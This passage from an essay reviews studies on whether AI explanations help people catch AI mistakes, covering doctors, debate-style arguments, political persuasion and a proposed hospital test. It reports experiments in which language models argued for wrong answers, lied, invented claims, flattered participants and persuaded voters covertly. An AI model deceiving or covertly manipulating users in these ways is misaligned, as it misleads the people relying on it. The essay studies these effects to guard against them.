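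A more mundane reason is also possible. The puzzle explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had solved only 10 of 16 puzzles and sometimes needed to be told how many shapes there were. The two sets of experiments differ in task, model and quality of explanation, so they can't show which of these mattered.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that readers need something to check. Its 320 participants read short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. With two tasks and four conditions, including no explanation, there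 were eight groups of 40 people. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The increase was smaller with the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because people found it overdone, and that style also slowed them down. About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% when they also saw a neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive styles, though this gap could be due to chance.

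These explanations were also written in words, so words alone don't explain the LSAT result. But a student who studies every week and has never failed a class may still fail this one. Everything in the explanation can be true even when the prediction is wrong, leaving the reader no mistake to find.

### Doctors and citations

Medical advice falls in between, because a doctor can check some of the reasons against a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatologists and trainees answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

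The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 right answers.

Agreement counts doctors who would have chosen the AI's answer anyway, so Chanda and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice could change the result. When the doctor was wrong and the AI right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the AI wrong, the doctor held firm 64.6% of the time. These averages conceal a large difference:

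| | Doctor thought a source supported the AI | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking the sources was sensible. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in at least one source, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers would seem well supported, so some doctors may have read a source generously because the answer had already convinced them.

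### Showing both sides

An obvious remedy is to give the reader arguments against the AI's answer as well as for it, as a debate does for its judge. Palod and colleagues gave one of their groups such an explanation. The table shows how often each group accepted the AI's answers:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
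| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

They conclude that reasoning text persuades without informing, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people tell them apart as much as the two-sided explanation did. The two-sided version did have the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most if errors do serious harm. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

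Arguments on both sides can also confuse people who already know the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. GPT-4o had written arguments for and against each answer. They added no evidence and only pointed to circumstances that might make the answer more or less likely. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The expected answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o's argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms.

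The changes below are relative to ratings without any argument. The first figure in each cell is for questions about social situations and the second for general knowledge.

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Without an argument, people rated right answers 1.8 and 1.9 points above wrong ones. With both arguments, the gap shrank to 1.0 and 1.5. Oddly, an argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that calling an obvious answer merely "plausible" makes people doubt it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, which may also explain part of the drop.

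The value of a two-sided explanation probably depends on who reads it. Palod's participants mostly couldn't solve the problems they were given, so an argument for the wrong answer could do little to reduce their accuracy. A specialist who already knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin gains nothing from a paragraph arguing that it isn't.

### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested in four experiments whether people learn from experience which systems deserve their trust. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer in all, half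 or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The table shows how often people ended up with the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments (123 and 128 participants), that conversation was about a question they had been unsure of. In the third (420 participants), it was about the correct answer they had been most confident in, and the adviser argued against it.

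| Fifth question | Adviser's record | Told the right answer each time | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. Feedback helped a lot, but people who were unsure still took the consistently wrong adviser's side 61% of the time, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 in a survey afterwards. Trust seemed to start high and fall with bad experiences, rather than build up with good ones.

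People also couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was making mistakes or trying to mislead them. Those who claimed expertise in a subject resisted bad advice no better than others, while those who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it somewhat better. Flattery in the model's first message was associated with success, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

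These conditions were harsh, since participants earned nothing for being right and few real systems argue for the wrong answer every time. Still, most people who consult an AI system rarely get prompt feedback. A doctor, for example, may never learn whether a different antibiotic would have worked better.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

The largest experiments on persuasion by language models concern politics, where questions often have no right answer. They measure how much a conversation with a model changes people's opinions, and researchers can separately check whether the model's factual claims were accurate.

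In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a model with web search to judge the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

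Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, but accuracy tended to fall:

- A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.
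- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.
- When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, persuasion by two open models, one small and one large, rose by an average of 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2.

In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

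The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate without changing how persuasive the models were. Most likely, people respond to the quantity of information, and models make more mistakes when pushed to produce a lot of it. A builder can't count on readers to find an explanation less convincing because it contains those mistakes.

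*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 4,790 conversations and found that calls to action were associated with larger shifts in opinion, while explicit sources and numbers were not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured, among other things, whether 14,779 people signed real petitions and gave money to charity. The models had sizable effects on these actions, but their effects on attitudes didn't predict their effects on behaviour. So shifts in stated opinion, like ratings of trust, may be a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

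The effects also shrink when people don't have to pay attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On one yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. About 40% of the people in the stealth persuasion group never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

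Warnings may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short notices saying that a model can sound confident without being accurate and may have instructions to persuade. A more specific notice named the side the AI was arguing for.

### Are true claims easier to argue for?

AI debate is based on the hope that the truth has an advantage in argument. Jones and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this, because their advisers had to argue for both right and wrong answers.

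In 677 pooled conversations where a language model disagreed with the participant and the model's record couldn't distort the comparison, the models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. This advantage depended on how confident people had been. The researchers estimate that it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 for those who were 90% confident. Almost all of it came from people who were confidently right and hard to persuade. Confidence made much less difference among people who were wrong, so the models could still correct many of them.

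The advantage also seems to require conversation. Among people who got no feedback in the third experiment, models won 81% of the early disagreements when the model was right and 48% when it was wrong. When a one-line hint replaced the conversation, people followed 25% of the right hints and 32% of the wrong ones. Talking evidently gives a listener with some knowledge a chance to expose a bad argument.

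Human advisers benefited more from being right than the model did. In the fourth experiment, they won 65% of the final disagreements when right and 33% when wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for the model. The model's higher win rate when right could be due to chance, and so could the difference between its benefit from being right and the humans'. But if better persuaders can defend wrong answers as well as right ones, being right will help less as models improve.

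The case is also weaker because the pooled advantage narrowly lost statistical significance when the researchers removed 12 conversations in which the model had conceded. And the advantage may arise simply because a language model argues better for the answer it would give if asked neutrally, which is usually the true one.

This is consistent with the political experiments, where false claims also didn't make the models more persuasive, though listeners often couldn't recognise those claims as false. True claims persuade best when listeners already know a good deal, but people usually consult an AI system about things they don't know. People can also feel sure when they're wrong. Of the answers that Jones's participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

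### A test that a builder could run

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations help its doctors choose antibiotics. The experiments above suggest the following test:

1. **Choose cases with known answers.** Take past cases on which specialists agree, and use the system's own answers, including its real mistakes. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Give each doctor 20 cases, 12 that the system got right and 8 that it got wrong. Tell the doctors that it makes mistakes, but not how many.
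2. **Assign doctors to groups at random.** One group works without the AI, one sees its answer, one sees the answer with the explanation, and one sees the answer with arguments for and against. Use the same cases and AI answers throughout.
3. **Test the tone separately.** *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied the correctness of a model's reasoning and its confident tone, to see which of them people's trust followed. The hospital could add a group that reads the same reasons in a more confident style. If agreement rises in that group, the doctors are responding to the style.
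4. **Match real use.** Give no feedback during the test if doctors normally get none. Let them skip the explanation, and record whether they open it, since an experiment that forces people to read can exaggerate the effect.
5. **Measure decisions first.** Record agreement, error recovery, accuracy and time. Ask about trust and clarity only at the end. If every doctor also answers before seeing the AI's answer, the hospital can count how many right answers they abandon, though committing themselves first may make them more stubborn.
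6. **Use enough people.** To detect a rise in error recovery from 30% to 40% reliably, each group needs about 350 judgments of wrong answers. At eight per doctor that means about 45 doctors, but one doctor's judgments tend to resemble one another, so 80 would be safer.
7. **Write down what counts as failure before starting.**

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the last step. An explanation that only persuades might raise agreement by 10 percentage points when the AI is right and lower error recovery by 10 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it is right 95% of the time, the same reactions raise accuracy by 9 points. The explanation therefore looks more useful as the AI gets more accurate. But the hospital could get the same benefit by telling doctors to follow the AI, and it employs doctors partly to catch the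 5% of cases the AI gets wrong.

The hospital should therefore compare error recovery with the explanation and with the bare answer alone. If recovery is lower with the explanation, the explanation has failed, even if agreement, accuracy and trust have all gone up. If recovery is about the same, the explanation may still save time or help a doctor defend a decision, but the hospital shouldn't count it as protection against the AI's mistakes. By this rule, the AI's explanations of the LSAT questions pass. The explanations of incomes and school results probably fail, since people who read them followed the AI more often when it was wrong.
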